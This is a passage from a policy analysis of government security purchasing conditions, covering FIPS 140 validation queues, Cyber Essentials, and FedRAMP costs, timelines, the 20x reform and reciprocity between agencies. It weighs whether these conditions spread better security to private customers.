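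In one recent case, private customers got better encryption before government buyers did. A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so software makers are moving to new "post-quantum" methods. OpenSSL, a free encryption library used in many products, included these methods in its ordinary release in April 2025. Its validated module received a certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later, as Hurst (2026) notes in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* Vendors then had to build that module into their own products. By December, only 23 of the 854 validation records Hurst had collected covered the main post-quantum methods, although web browsers were already using post-quantum encryption. The certificate cannot have caused the early releases, but the prospect of later government sales may have encouraged them.

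Long queues for review explain part of such delays. The programme began reviewing modules under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, and had completed 19 by February 2024. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the programme then offered provisional validation to modules that had been waiting since before 2024. In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and only seven certificates issued during August and September, and estimated that the programme had about 15 people for the work. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security component shows at least 377 days in process, including 329 before review began. For an Intel module, sec-certs recorded at least 341 days, including 250 of waiting.

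The queue has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) still had 182 modules on 24 November, but only 12 of the 174 it displayed were waiting for a review to start, and eight of those had been waiting for less than a month. Review is still slow. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that the software company SafeLogic submitted a post-quantum module on 19 May 2026. Six months later, the module was still on NIST's list with reviewers' comments to settle. Laboratories and vendors can also cause delays, because the laboratory has to pay a fee before review begins and the vendor may have to fix the module.

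Validation time matters because the government keeps raising the requirement. Certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, and NIST had said that agencies could use the modules they covered in new systems only until then. A vendor selling the same product to everyone would have to withhold new encryption from private customers until it was certified. Hardly any vendor would accept that, so slow validation gives vendors a strong reason to maintain two versions.

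### The software attestation after SolarWinds

In 2020, attackers reached federal agencies through an update to network software from the company SolarWinds. The White House responded by requiring agencies to get a signed form before using certain third-party software, in which the producer attested to secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency designed the form, and Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes it as an attempt to standardize how the government evaluates its software suppliers.

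In principle, this condition was well suited to spread beyond government sales. A company reviews its code and protects its build servers before it knows who will buy the software, and running a separate, less careful development process for other customers would be expensive. But the form was a self-attestation, so a company could sign it without changing anything. The Pentagon had already had problems with self-attestation. In 2019, auditors examined nine of its contractors and found that the companies were missing many of the required security controls.

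The general requirement that agencies collect a security attestation form from software producers ended on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded the two White House memos behind it, M-22-18 and M-23-16. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from designing requirements for their own needs. Agencies may still ask for the form and may write contracts that require a software producer to supply, on request, a list of the components in its product.

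Vought's memo gives no figures for the cost of the form or its effect on security. "Unproven" is fair, because nobody had shown that the form made software safer, but the memo doesn't show that it failed. A useful test would have compared flaws in the products of companies that had to sign the form with flaws in similar products that the government did not buy. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that each agency can now set its own requirements. A producer may therefore face several different forms, or none, and has less reason to reorganize its whole development process around any of them.

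### Cyber Essentials in Britain

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate that shows a company has basic protection against common internet attacks. It covers firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the ordinary certificate, the company answers a questionnaire that a board member signs and an outside body checks. For Cyber Essentials Plus, someone also tests the company's systems. Both certificates last a year. The scheme began in June 2014, and the government soon made the certificate compulsory for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services.

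This is close to a developer-level condition because it concerns the supplier's own computers. If a law firm installs updates to win a government contract, those updates will usually protect its other clients' files too.

Uptake of Cyber Essentials has grown quickly. The official evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), reports a rise from 500 certificates a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. The *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that oversees the scheme, reports 37,298 ordinary certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025. That was 19% more than the year before. About 31% of large British businesses had a certificate in 2023, but only 3.8% of small ones and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff.

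The purchasing rule explains part of this growth. In a survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, 35% gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified, the most common answer. The requirement has also spread down supply chains, with 15% of the holders requiring the certificate from their own suppliers and another third considering it. Among 516 organisations that had never held one, 23% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier. The scheme has also created a market for assessors, with over 900 working at more than 340 firms.

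Whether it has made companies more secure is less certain. In the survey, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security. Pye Tait Consulting reasonably attributed the uncertified organisations' answers to overconfidence, but that means confidence is a poor measure of security in either group. Holders also said they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate. If they were right, the government was often paying for certification of work that companies would have done anyway.

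The survey could not settle this. The scheme's certifiers sent the survey link to their own customers, while researchers telephoned a sample of uncertified organisations, only 6% of which agreed to answer. Organisations that chose to get certified probably already differed from the others. Pye Tait Consulting considered a better test, following organisations from before certification to at least a year after, but chose to compare certified and uncertified organisations instead, partly because it was faster.

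Insurance claims are better evidence because they record actual losses. Feryal Clark, then the minister for cybersecurity, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme improved security. According to NCSC, the figure came from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. An earlier comparison of claims in 2022 found that certified organisations made 80% fewer than others with the same policy. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but a company careful enough to get certified may also be careful about passwords, backups and suspicious emails. The figures therefore support a link between certification and fewer losses, but they don't show how much of the difference certification caused.

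The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that cyberattacks in Britain were at record highs when Clark spoke. That is weak evidence against the scheme, because most British businesses had no certificate.

### Has FedRAMP changed ordinary cloud products?

People often cite federal cybersecurity rules as proof that purchasing conditions can change an industry. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Schoemaker (2024) writes that companies often carry federal requirements over to their commercial business. Schoemaker adds that the government's position as a major customer has made its cybersecurity framework a "de facto standard" worldwide.

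This is plausible, but no causal evidence supports it. Schoemaker cites the size of federal spending and the views of lawmakers and industry leaders, but does not compare products before and after a federal rule. Foreign governments and companies may have adopted the American framework because it was free and well written. Its popularity is also weak evidence about FedRAMP, which adds an assessor, an approval and years of monitoring to a list of controls.

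Individual products give some reason to doubt that purchasing rules have changed industry practice. Microsoft sells GCC High, the suite FedRAMP approved in 2024, as a separate cloud for sensitive government data, and OpenAI's models first reached agencies through Microsoft's government cloud. A vendor could add a control to either government service without changing the commercial one.

Commercial customers could still see some benefit. If an assessor finds a flaw in code that both versions share, the company will presumably fix it in both. A smaller company with only one version of its product would have to bring the whole product up to the standard, so FedRAMP may do more for the customers of small vendors than for Microsoft's. But small companies are the most likely to be put off by the cost.

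A study like Simcoe and Toffel's could test whether FedRAMP approval leads cloud companies to improve security for their private customers. It would take companies that sought approval at about the same time and compare those that found an agency sponsor with those that did not, measuring how quickly each fixed known flaws for its private customers in the following years. Luck plays some part in finding a sponsor, so the two groups might be fairly similar at the start. The data would be hard to get, because FedRAMP monitors only the version that agencies use.

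### Why some practices spread and others did not

The clearest contrast is between the Orange Book's C2 class and its higher classes, which had the same government buyer, the same evaluators and many of the same vendors. Vendors could reach C2 by improving products they already sold, and ordinary businesses had some use for access controls and logs. The higher classes required expensive redesign for controls that commercial customers would not use. LEED also benefited private buyers, through higher rents. A government condition seems to spread when private customers already have a reason to want the practice and providing it does not cost the seller too much.

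Purchasing rules are also more likely to change industry practice when suppliers use the same products and systems for government and private customers. C2 reached private customers because vendors submitted their standard product, and Cyber Essentials protects a supplier's other clients because it covers the computers the supplier uses for everyone. With a separate FIPS module or government cloud, a vendor can easily limit the required protections to government customers.

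Green buildings are the exception, since a city hall and a private office block are separate products. Green building spread to private construction because architects learned it on public projects and private developers could then hire them. This is some evidence that a government requirement for AI assurance could help private buyers by training assessors they can hire.

The rule also has to last, and approval has to keep up with the product. Cyber Essentials has been in force since 2014, and companies renew their certificates by completing a questionnaire, while the software attestation stopped being a general requirement within four years. FIPS 140 has lasted much longer, but its reviews are so slow that government users can end up with older protection than the public.

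A practice can spread without making anyone safer. Simcoe and Toffel counted registered buildings and trained professionals, and Lipner counted evaluated products that were no harder to attack. The British insurance figures come closest to measuring harm, but they do not separate the effect of the certificate from the habits of the companies that chose to get it.

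## What does FedRAMP cost, and how long does it take?

How a vendor responds to a government condition depends on the cost of meeting it, and there are few reliable figures for the cost of FedRAMP. The best come from GAO's January 2024 study. GAO sent a questionnaire about authorizations from 2020 to 2022 to six agencies and 13 cloud companies, three of them small businesses. It chose the agencies partly by how many services they had sponsored. It drew eight of the companies at random from recently authorized services and picked the other five because agencies used their services most. GAO acknowledges that a sample this small can't represent all agencies or companies.

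### What agencies and companies reported spending

Five of the six agencies estimated the cost of sponsoring 59 services. The Department of Labor did not track these costs, and two of the other agencies had no figures for another 23 services.

| Agency | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost per service |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services, central office | 16 | $69,000 on average |
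| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 on average |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average |

Most of these numbers are rough because, for 47 of the 59 services, the agency gave only an average, usually calculated by multiplying typical staff hours by a typical wage. Agencies also counted different things. Homeland Security and the Treasury included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the cloud service, and Homeland Security also included yearly reassessments. But Homeland Security also reported the lowest single figure, so differences in what agencies counted can't explain all of the variation.

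Eight companies estimated their costs at between $300,000 and $3.7 million, with an average of roughly $1.5 million. The full cost was probably higher, because although all eight counted the assessor's fee, four left out their own staff and contractors, and only three counted the work of updating their infrastructure. One company's figure of $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business that counted staff, contractors, the assessor and infrastructure reported $3 million.

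Engineering can therefore cost far more than the assessment. Eight companies told GAO that changing their services to meet the requirements was expensive and slow, often because they had built the services for commercial customers. Two had to change how they encrypted data to comply with FIPS 140-3. Four had to do work such as vulnerability management twice, for both their commercial and federal services. In the vendor-choice model, this duplicate work is part of *D*, the cost of keeping a separate government version.

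Staff time is harder to price. FedRAMP required companies to use its own templates, and one company had to write entirely new security documents to fit them. Assessors also interpreted the requirements differently, which one company said could raise its costs significantly.

GAO did not separately report the yearly cost of maintaining an approval, and the work involved will soon change for most companies. FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans that most Rev5 services run "insufficient" and made new rules for finding and fixing vulnerabilities mandatory from 7 December 2026. A company that does not follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose its certification.

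### Does anyone track the real costs now?

OMB set up FedRAMP partly to save money. But when GAO did its study, OMB asked agencies only for their total spending on cloud security, so it could not tell how much they spent sponsoring FedRAMP authorizations or whether the programme saved money. David Hinchman, a director at GAO, told a workshop in September 2024 that an agency that cannot show its chief financial officer a cost estimate faces a "huge" obstacle to getting funds, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

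GAO had recommended that OMB tell agencies to track and report what they spend on sponsorship. GAO now lists the recommendation as "Closed – Implemented" because Young's July 2024 memo requires agencies to report these costs.

The recommendation was only for guidance, so GAO could close it without new cost figures. The recommendation also covered only agency spending, and companies bear most of the expense.

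The 2022 Act requires FedRAMP to regularly review what companies pay for independent assessments, but companies hire the assessors privately, so FedRAMP doesn't see the bills. In January 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* proposed that every company report the price, hours and dates of its assessments or eventually lose its certification. Thirty commenters responded. They objected that the prices were private business information and that services differ too much to compare, and some warned that companies might falsify their figures.

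FedRAMP dropped the plan in February. According to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), it will have to rely on "limited publicly available information". The objection about comparing services is weaker than it sounds, because several hundred companies' bills could show whether assessments under the new 20x process cost less than those under Rev5, even if comparing two bills may not help a buyer much. Without that data, nobody can say with confidence whether the reform has made approval cheaper.

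### How much federal business makes approval worthwhile?

Suppose a company spends $1 million to get approved and $300,000 a year for three years to stay approved, a total of $1.9 million. If its profit before these costs is 20% of its federal sales, it needs $9.5 million in federal sales over the three years to break even (1.9 ÷ 0.2), or about $3.2 million a year. The $1 million is within the range that companies gave GAO, but the annual cost and the profit margin are assumptions. The table shows how much the break-even sales depend on them.

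| Case | Total cost | Federal sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $1.9 million | $9.5 million over three years |
| Initial cost of $300,000, GAO's lowest company estimate | $1.2 million | $6 million over three years |
| Initial cost of $3.7 million, GAO's highest | $4.6 million | $23 million over three years |
| Approval takes the first year, leaving two years of sales and upkeep | $1.6 million | $8 million over two years |
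| Margin of 60% instead of 20% | $1.9 million | $3.2 million over three years |

The margin matters most for software companies, which may keep much more than 20 cents of each dollar of revenue if they can sell an existing product to one more customer at little extra cost.

In the basic example, a company with federal sales of $1 million a year would lose money even if someone else paid for the initial approval, because it would earn $200,000 a year and spend $300,000 on upkeep. These costs exclude many small companies and give large companies reason not to seek approval for specialized products that only one or two agencies want. The leading AI developers can easily afford $1.9 million, but the cost of FedRAMP may leave agencies with fewer smaller competitors to choose from.

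The risk of not finding a sponsor raises the threshold. If a company has to spend the $1 million before it knows whether an agency will sponsor it, and it has a 50% chance of finding a sponsor, it needs the prospect of $14.5 million in sales. Some agencies told companies that they wanted a service but did not want to pay for sponsoring it. These agencies had a reason to wait, since the first agency pays for the initial review and later ones can reuse it.

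### Renting space on an approved platform

A company can avoid much of the initial cost by running its product on a platform that another company has already taken through FedRAMP, because the product inherits many of the required controls from the platform. GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes*, which describes the company's own hosting service, says customers can concentrate on their application.

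In June, Edwards (2026) reported in *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech* that the AI company Vannevar had obtained a High authorization for its homeland security software through the platform company Knox Systems. In August, Knox Systems (2026) announced a Moderate authorization for Fieldguide, which sells AI tools for audit work. SimpliGov, whose software helps agencies run their programmes, received a High authorization in September (Knox Systems, 2026).

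A host that spreads the cost of one set of controls over many tenants can charge each of them less than the tenant would spend on its own controls. Suppose, with invented prices, that a host charges $250,000 a year and the company spends $150,000 preparing its application. Three years would cost the company $900,000, and it would break even at $4.5 million in federal sales instead of $9.5 million.

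Hosting makes it less likely that private customers will benefit. Fieldguide's authorization covers its "federal environment", and a company that rents such an environment can leave its commercial service unchanged. In the vendor-choice model, hosting lowers *D*, so more companies accept the government's condition, but fewer have a reason to extend it to all their customers.

### How long approval takes

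Published waiting times for FedRAMP range from under a month to three years, largely because they measure different parts of the process.

| Period | Reported time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 12 to 18 months | Review of a new product, according to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group |
| Start of fiscal year 2025 (October 2024) | Over one year, sometimes nearly two | Final authorization |
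| Start of fiscal year 2025 | Two to three years | The entire process, for a new company that found a sponsor |
| September 2025 | Under 30 days | FedRAMP's final review |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | 108 days | From the start of the second 20x pilot to its first approvals |
| August to October 2026 | 58 days | From the opening of Class C applications to the first full certification |

The first four rows come from FedRAMP (2025). FedRAMP described itself as "a program operating in crisis" at the start of fiscal year 2025, when it had nearly 90 services waiting and planned to complete only 50 authorizations. By the end of the year, it had cleared the Rev5 backlog and completed 131 Rev5 authorizations, compared with an average of fewer than 50 authorizations a year over the five years to mid-2024 (FedRAMP, 2025).

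The 30-day figure leaves out most of a company's wait, including the time to rebuild the service, hire an assessor and, under Rev5, find a sponsor and get through the agency's own review. The 58-day figure comes from a single company and excludes any preparation before applications opened.

20x sometimes gets credit for improvements that mostly happened under Rev5. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, wrote that 20x had cut the wait from 12–18 months to an average of five weeks by July 2025. But 20x was then a pilot that produced only 13 authorizations that fiscal year.

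Companies also had to wait after approval. The Business Software Alliance said that reviews of significant changes to approved products took 4 to 12 months. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months could have several versions waiting at once. These delays give companies a strong reason to freeze a separate version for the government and keep updating the commercial one. FedRAMP itself concluded that its requirements had "effectively forced" companies to make government versions that were worse and more expensive than their commercial products. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was aimed at government. FedRAMP's leaders were promoting a replacement when they wrote this, but their conclusion fits what the four companies told GAO about duplicate work.

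FedRAMP has begun letting companies notify customers of significant changes instead of asking permission first. This could help private customers more than a faster initial approval would, because it makes it practical for a company to maintain a single version of a product that changes often.

### What 20x changes

FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025. Under Rev5, a company describes in writing how it meets each control, and an assessor checks the description at one point in time. Under 20x, the company must show that it achieves certain security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and keep the evidence up to date, using automated checks where possible.

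For example, a Rev5 company might write a paragraph about how it closes the accounts of departing employees, and the assessor would read it and test a sample of accounts. A 20x company could run a daily program that compares the staff list with the list of active accounts and reports any mismatch in a format that an agency's software can read. An account left open by mistake would then show up within a day instead of at the next annual assessment.

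If the program behind a check like this ignores contractors' accounts, it will report a perfect score while former contractors can still log in. Someone independent therefore has to examine the code as well as the result. In the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when assessors had examined the code and companies had clearly defined what counted as a failure. But assessors also said they were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover, which is a serious gap in a scheme that depends on their judgment.

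The Consolidated Rules for 2026 turned 20x from a pilot into a regular route, and FedRAMP says the rules will remain valid until the end of 2028. They also bring parts of 20x into Rev5, so existing services must also change. From 1 January 2027, companies must include every indicator in a yearly independent assessment, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

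Classes B, C and D correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels. Class A is new, and Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x Roadmap* (2026) describes it as a time-limited entry tier. A company can apply for it with a recent readiness report, the preliminary check that used to earn the "FedRAMP Ready" label. FedRAMP (2026) wants companies to start small and invest more as agencies show interest. *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026), by the assessment firm Coalfire, explains that companies no longer need an agency sponsor for Class B or C. In the break-even example with even odds of finding a sponsor, removing the sponsor requirement would lower the sales needed to break even from $14.5 million to $9.5 million, though the company would still have to find agencies willing to buy.

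### The marketplace in November 2026

Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certification under 20x in late October 2026. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gave the position on 3 November:

| Class | 20x applications opened | Full 20x certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 August 2026 | 7 | None reported |
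| B | 31 August 2026 | 0 | 12, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | 31 August 2026 | 1 (Perplexity) | About 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| D | Not yet open | 0 | None reported |

Eight full certifications is a small number compared with the roughly 660 certified services that FedRAMP contacted in a July test. Companies with pilot certifications must still move to the full rules or lose their listing. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic and Cisco, had begun the process. That figure measures interest better than progress, because FedRAMP opened this stage in July to any company that wanted to join.

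Class D, which matters most for sensitive government work, is further behind. FedRAMP proposed requirements for a Class D pilot on 15 October. On 16 November it announced a pilot for another new class, G, which came from a proposal on services that government bodies themselves offer.

### Faster approval with fewer staff and little usage data

FedRAMP cleared its backlog in a year when its budget was halved and its staff fell from about 80 to 28, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Better methods may explain part of this, but FedRAMP also moved nearly all its staff to the backlog and narrowed its reviews. Its board told reviewers to make sure that agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. The shorter wait therefore does not show that FedRAMP can do the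 old review in a twelfth of the time.

The first 20x pilot also strained the smaller office. FedRAMP received 27 submissions, and its director, Pete Waterman, said that the office "didn't have the staff for it" and that too many submissions were not good enough, MeriTalk reported. FedRAMP restricted entry to the second pilot, which drew 14 qualifying submissions. Nearly 100 products are now on their way, so automation will have to save reviewers a lot of time.

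It is also hard to tell how much agencies use the services that 20x approves. FedRAMP says the pilot products have seen "wide-scale usage across government" but admits that it lacks the data to show this. In July 2026, it stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse authorizations. A company deciding whether to apply therefore has little public evidence about its likely federal sales, the most important number in the break-even calculation.

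Some agencies are also making certification less important for winning business. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (28 July 2026) bars the department's purchasing documents from stating or implying that a company must already have FedRAMP certification to compete for or win a contract. The winner still needs the department's own ATO, and to get it must supply at least a security assessment report, diagrams of the system and its data flows, an inventory of its equipment and software, and vulnerability scans.

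The department cited speed and competition as its reasons, and its own authorization could take as little as 60 days, according to FedScoop's *VA won’t require existing FedRAMP certification for cloud contracts, memo reveals* (2026). The change removes much of the risk in the break-even example for a small company, which can win the contract before spending the money. But it also gives companies less reason to get certified before a sale. Zack Schwartz, the deputy chief information officer who signed the memo, has described the department as the largest customer of nearly all its technology vendors. If those vendors decide that the department's ATO is enough, other agencies may have fewer certified products to choose from.

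## Do agencies accept each other's approvals?

Each agency signs its own ATO, but agencies can share the evidence behind it. Under reciprocity, one government body accepts another's assessment instead of doing its own. This is the main saving that FedRAMP is meant to provide.

Suppose six agencies want the same service and a full assessment costs $400,000. Six separate assessments would cost $2.4 million. If all six rely on one assessment, and each spends $50,000 checking how it will use the service, the total is $700,000. But if the five later agencies also repeat half of the assessment each, the total rises to $1.7 million, and more than half of the saving is lost.

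### What the 2022 law presumes

Congress made reuse the default. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency must check whether a service already has a FedRAMP authorization before starting the authorization process. If it does, the agency must use the existing assessment "to the extent practicable" and presume that it is adequate for an ATO.

An agency can overcome this presumption if its head determines that there is a "demonstrable need" for further security requirements, or if the agency finds the existing material "wholly or substantially deficient" and puts its reasons in writing. Young added in M-24-15 that the presumption holds only for uses at or below the approval's impact level, and only while the company keeps up its continuous monitoring.

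Under the presumption, a department that processes benefit claims can assume the assessor properly tested the provider's encryption. The department still has to decide which caseworkers get accounts and whether they may download claims to their laptops.

An early draft of Young's memo went further and said agencies needed no additional controls or assessments. The Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee (FSCAC), a group of officials and company representatives that advises GSA, collected its members' objections in its *Annual Report to Congress and the General Services Administration (GSA) Administrator* (2024). One member called the sentence "factually incorrect", because FedRAMP covers only about two-thirds of the controls that an ATO requires and the agency must evaluate the rest. The final memo omitted the sentence. Agencies therefore have to do some of the work that vendors see as duplication.

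Under rules that took effect in July 2026, an agency may not require more information from a certified service than FedRAMP does, unless the agency's head or a delegate determines there is a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies also need the same justification to insist on a Rev5 certification over a 20x one. They may still ask a company to clarify its documents.

FedRAMP can't enforce this itself. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* describes the programme as "not an oversight or enforcement body" and points to OMB, GAO and the departments' inspectors general. The section of the law that contains the presumption expires on 23 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. In July 2026, FSCAC discussed whether a renewed law should explain what the presumption means in practice, but made no recommendation.

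### How often agencies reuse an assessment

Published counts measure different things. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) and its 2024 study counted the FedRAMP authorizations in use at the 24 largest agencies. FedRAMP once published the number of security packages that agencies reused, and ExecutiveGov reported that number for two years. The latest figures, in GSA's *FSCAC July 27, 2026 public meeting agenda and minutes* (2026), come from the ATO letters that agencies send to FedRAMP.

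| Date | Number | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 390 | Authorizations at 24 agencies |
| July 2019 | 926 | Authorizations at 24 agencies |
| April 2023 | 1,478 | Authorizations at 24 agencies |
| Fiscal year 2021 | 2,864 | Security packages reused |
| Fiscal year 2022 | 4,573 | Security packages reused |
| July 2026 | 3,320 | Active ATOs reported to FedRAMP |

GAO's count of FedRAMP authorizations rose by 137% in the first two years and by about 60% in the next four. This shows that agencies used FedRAMP more, but the count includes both first authorizations of new products and reuse of existing ones.

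The 2026 data allow a rough estimate of reuse. The 3,320 active ATOs covered 590 certified services. At most 590 ATOs can be the first for their service, so at least 2,730 (82%) came after another official had already authorized the same service. Reuse is clearly common, even if some of these later ATOs came from different offices of the same department.

Active ATOs are also spread very unevenly across services. The average is 5.6 per service, but some services have hundreds and others have one or none. In May 2026, the Marketplace listed 51 authorizations for the file-sharing service Box, 36 for one of Qualtrics' survey products, and one each for ChatGPT and Gemini for Government. Many entries showed zero, partly because the list includes services still seeking approval. The figures for single products may be unreliable, since FedRAMP also listed PagerDuty, an alerting service, with one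 authorization and 64 reuses.

The 216 older services, most of which gained approval in 2020 or earlier, average 9.5 active ATOs, compared with 3.4 for the 374 newer ones. FSCAC took this as evidence that adoption grows over time. That probably explains part of the difference, but FedRAMP also began with basic computing infrastructure, which nearly every agency needs, and later approved more specialized software.

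A low number could mean that only one agency wants the product, rather than that agencies refuse to reuse an assessment. Rex Booth, a member of FSCAC, doubted that the data showed a problem with adoption. He suggested comparing agencies' system inventories to find where they had separately authorized the same service.

Nobody has published such a comparison, and there is no good figure for how often agencies repeat an assessment. An ATO letter shows that a second agency approved the service, but not how many of the tests it repeated. If agencies comply with the new duty to notify FedRAMP of extra demands, their notices could eventually supply this figure, but GSA warns that agencies already report their ATOs inconsistently.

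In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they did not always use FedRAMP. One of them was using 90 cloud services without FedRAMP authorization, and the other 14 were using a total of 157.

A shortage of authorized services explains some of this. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), 15 of 24 agencies reported difficulty obtaining authorized services, and some accepted the risk of using an unauthorized one. NASA officials said that authorized services could not meet all their needs, particularly for work with outside scientists. The Department of Housing and Urban Development began buying from an approved vendor. The vendor then gave up its authorization because maintaining it cost too much, so the department had to start again with another company.

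### Why officials look again

The official who signs an ATO is accountable for it. An unnecessary second review wastes some of the agency's money and time, but if the official skips the review and an attacker exploits a flaw it would have caught, an investigation will name the official.

Branko Bokan, who represents the government's cybersecurity agency on FSCAC, called inspectors general a major barrier because agencies do what they expect their auditors to want (GSA, *FSCAC June 8, 2026 public meeting agenda and minutes*, 2026). But FedRAMP reports that auditors have faulted agencies for sticking to old processes. Both could be right, since different auditors may well read the rules differently.

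Another agency's decision may also be based on a different use of the service. If the first agency left a weakness unfixed because it kept only public documents in the service, its approval would not reassure an agency that wants to store medical records there. At the July meeting, Vu Nguyen of the Justice Department and Hemant Baidwan of Knox Systems stressed the need to see which risks earlier agencies had accepted and what protections they had added. FSCAC had asked OMB in 2023 for a minimum standard of acceptable risk, so that an approval would mean much the same thing whichever agency gave it.

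Some distrust of other agencies' work is justified. GAO examined authorizations at four agencies in 2019 and found that none had consistently completed the key steps. One of the four was GSA, which runs FedRAMP. GSA's assessment report for one system did not summarize the test results, which a second agency would most want to read. Reuse can also spread a weak review. Agencies' early adoption of Microsoft's GCC High helped it win FedRAMP authorization despite the doubts of FedRAMP's own reviewers.

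Other reasons have little to do with risk. Many agencies copy information by hand from FedRAMP documents into their own systems, and FSCAC members noted that the contractors who do this work may have an incentive to preserve it. Booth said that many vendors, especially small ones, are afraid that objecting to unnecessary demands would damage their relationship with the customer.

Old habits also affect how quickly products can change. By June 2026, fewer than a quarter of approved companies had switched to notifying agencies about significant changes instead of asking permission. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, thought this was partly because agencies kept asking for the old process.

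### The Pentagon's extra levels

The Defense Department has added its own requirements to FedRAMP's. It sorts cloud services into impact levels. Level 2 is for the least sensitive information, levels 4 and 5 are for controlled but unclassified information, and level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. A FedRAMP Moderate approval has generally been enough for level 2. At levels 4 and 5, the vendor starts with the FedRAMP package but must also meet further requirements and get a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency, and the military office that wants the service still signs its own ATO.

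These levels give vendors a reason to split their products. One FSCAC member wrote that some companies run separate government services to reach level 4 or 5, which involve separating government customers from others. The member thought a more common reason was that commercial customers don't want FedRAMP's requirements. For example, they may dislike the cost and trouble of phishing-resistant logins, even though these would make them safer. *B* is then negative in the vendor-choice model, and a shared assessment doesn't change that.

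FSCAC therefore opposed any ban on separate government clouds. Young did not ban them, but told FedRAMP not to encourage or require them, partly because security improvements made for the government could reach all of a company's customers if they shared the same cloud.

When defence contractors store sensitive Pentagon information in an outside cloud, the service needs either FedRAMP Moderate approval or "equivalent" security. In a December 2023 memo, the Pentagon's chief information officer defined equivalence as meeting every control in the Moderate baseline, as confirmed by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor. The service doesn't qualify until every weakness the assessor finds has been fixed.

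This is stricter than FedRAMP itself, because an agency can sign an ATO while known weaknesses remain open. The difference makes some sense, because a government official who signs an ATO has looked at those weaknesses and accepted them, while a contractor using an equivalent service relies on the assessor's evidence without any official's acceptance. But it also means that the Pentagon could accept a service with a FedRAMP approval and reject one without it, even if their security were identical.

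### State and foreign schemes

American states have built their own versions of FedRAMP. GovRAMP, a non-profit called StateRAMP until 2025, reviews cloud services for state and local governments and offers a faster route to companies that already have a FedRAMP approval. An FSCAC member praised it in 2023 for not requiring companies to have a sponsor and for its reciprocity with HITRUST, a private security certification. Each state or city chooses whether to accept a GovRAMP approval.

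Texas state agencies can't contract for a cloud service that lacks certification under the state's TX-RAMP scheme, which recognizes both GovRAMP and FedRAMP approvals, according to Elevate Consult's *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*. A company with a FedRAMP approval can therefore sell to these agencies without starting again.

It is harder to get FedRAMP to accept outside certifications. Young told it to set criteria for doing so, mainly for Low-impact services. In January, FedRAMP (2026) proposed using existing outside assessments to let agencies quickly try services for low-risk purposes. One FSCAC member had doubted that broader acceptance was feasible, arguing that no other framework examines a cloud service as strictly as FedRAMP does. Approvals seem to carry over most easily from a demanding scheme to a less demanding one.

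Approvals carry over less well between countries. Japan's ISMAP, which began in 2020, keeps a list of cloud services that government bodies are, in principle, supposed to buy from. To be listed, a provider needs an audit against ISMAP's own standards by a firm registered with the scheme. An American company can reuse much of its FedRAMP evidence because the two sets of controls overlap, but it still has to pay for the Japanese audit.

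Australia's IRAP is a programme for assessors, who check services against the government's Information Security Manual. Their reports do not certify services, and each agency reads them and decides for itself whether to approve a service. Australia used to keep a central list of certified cloud services but closed it in 2020. Its agencies can now share evidence, but they are not expected to presume that it is adequate. This is close to how FedRAMP's current leaders describe their own programme, except that American agencies must justify asking for more.

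### What has to match

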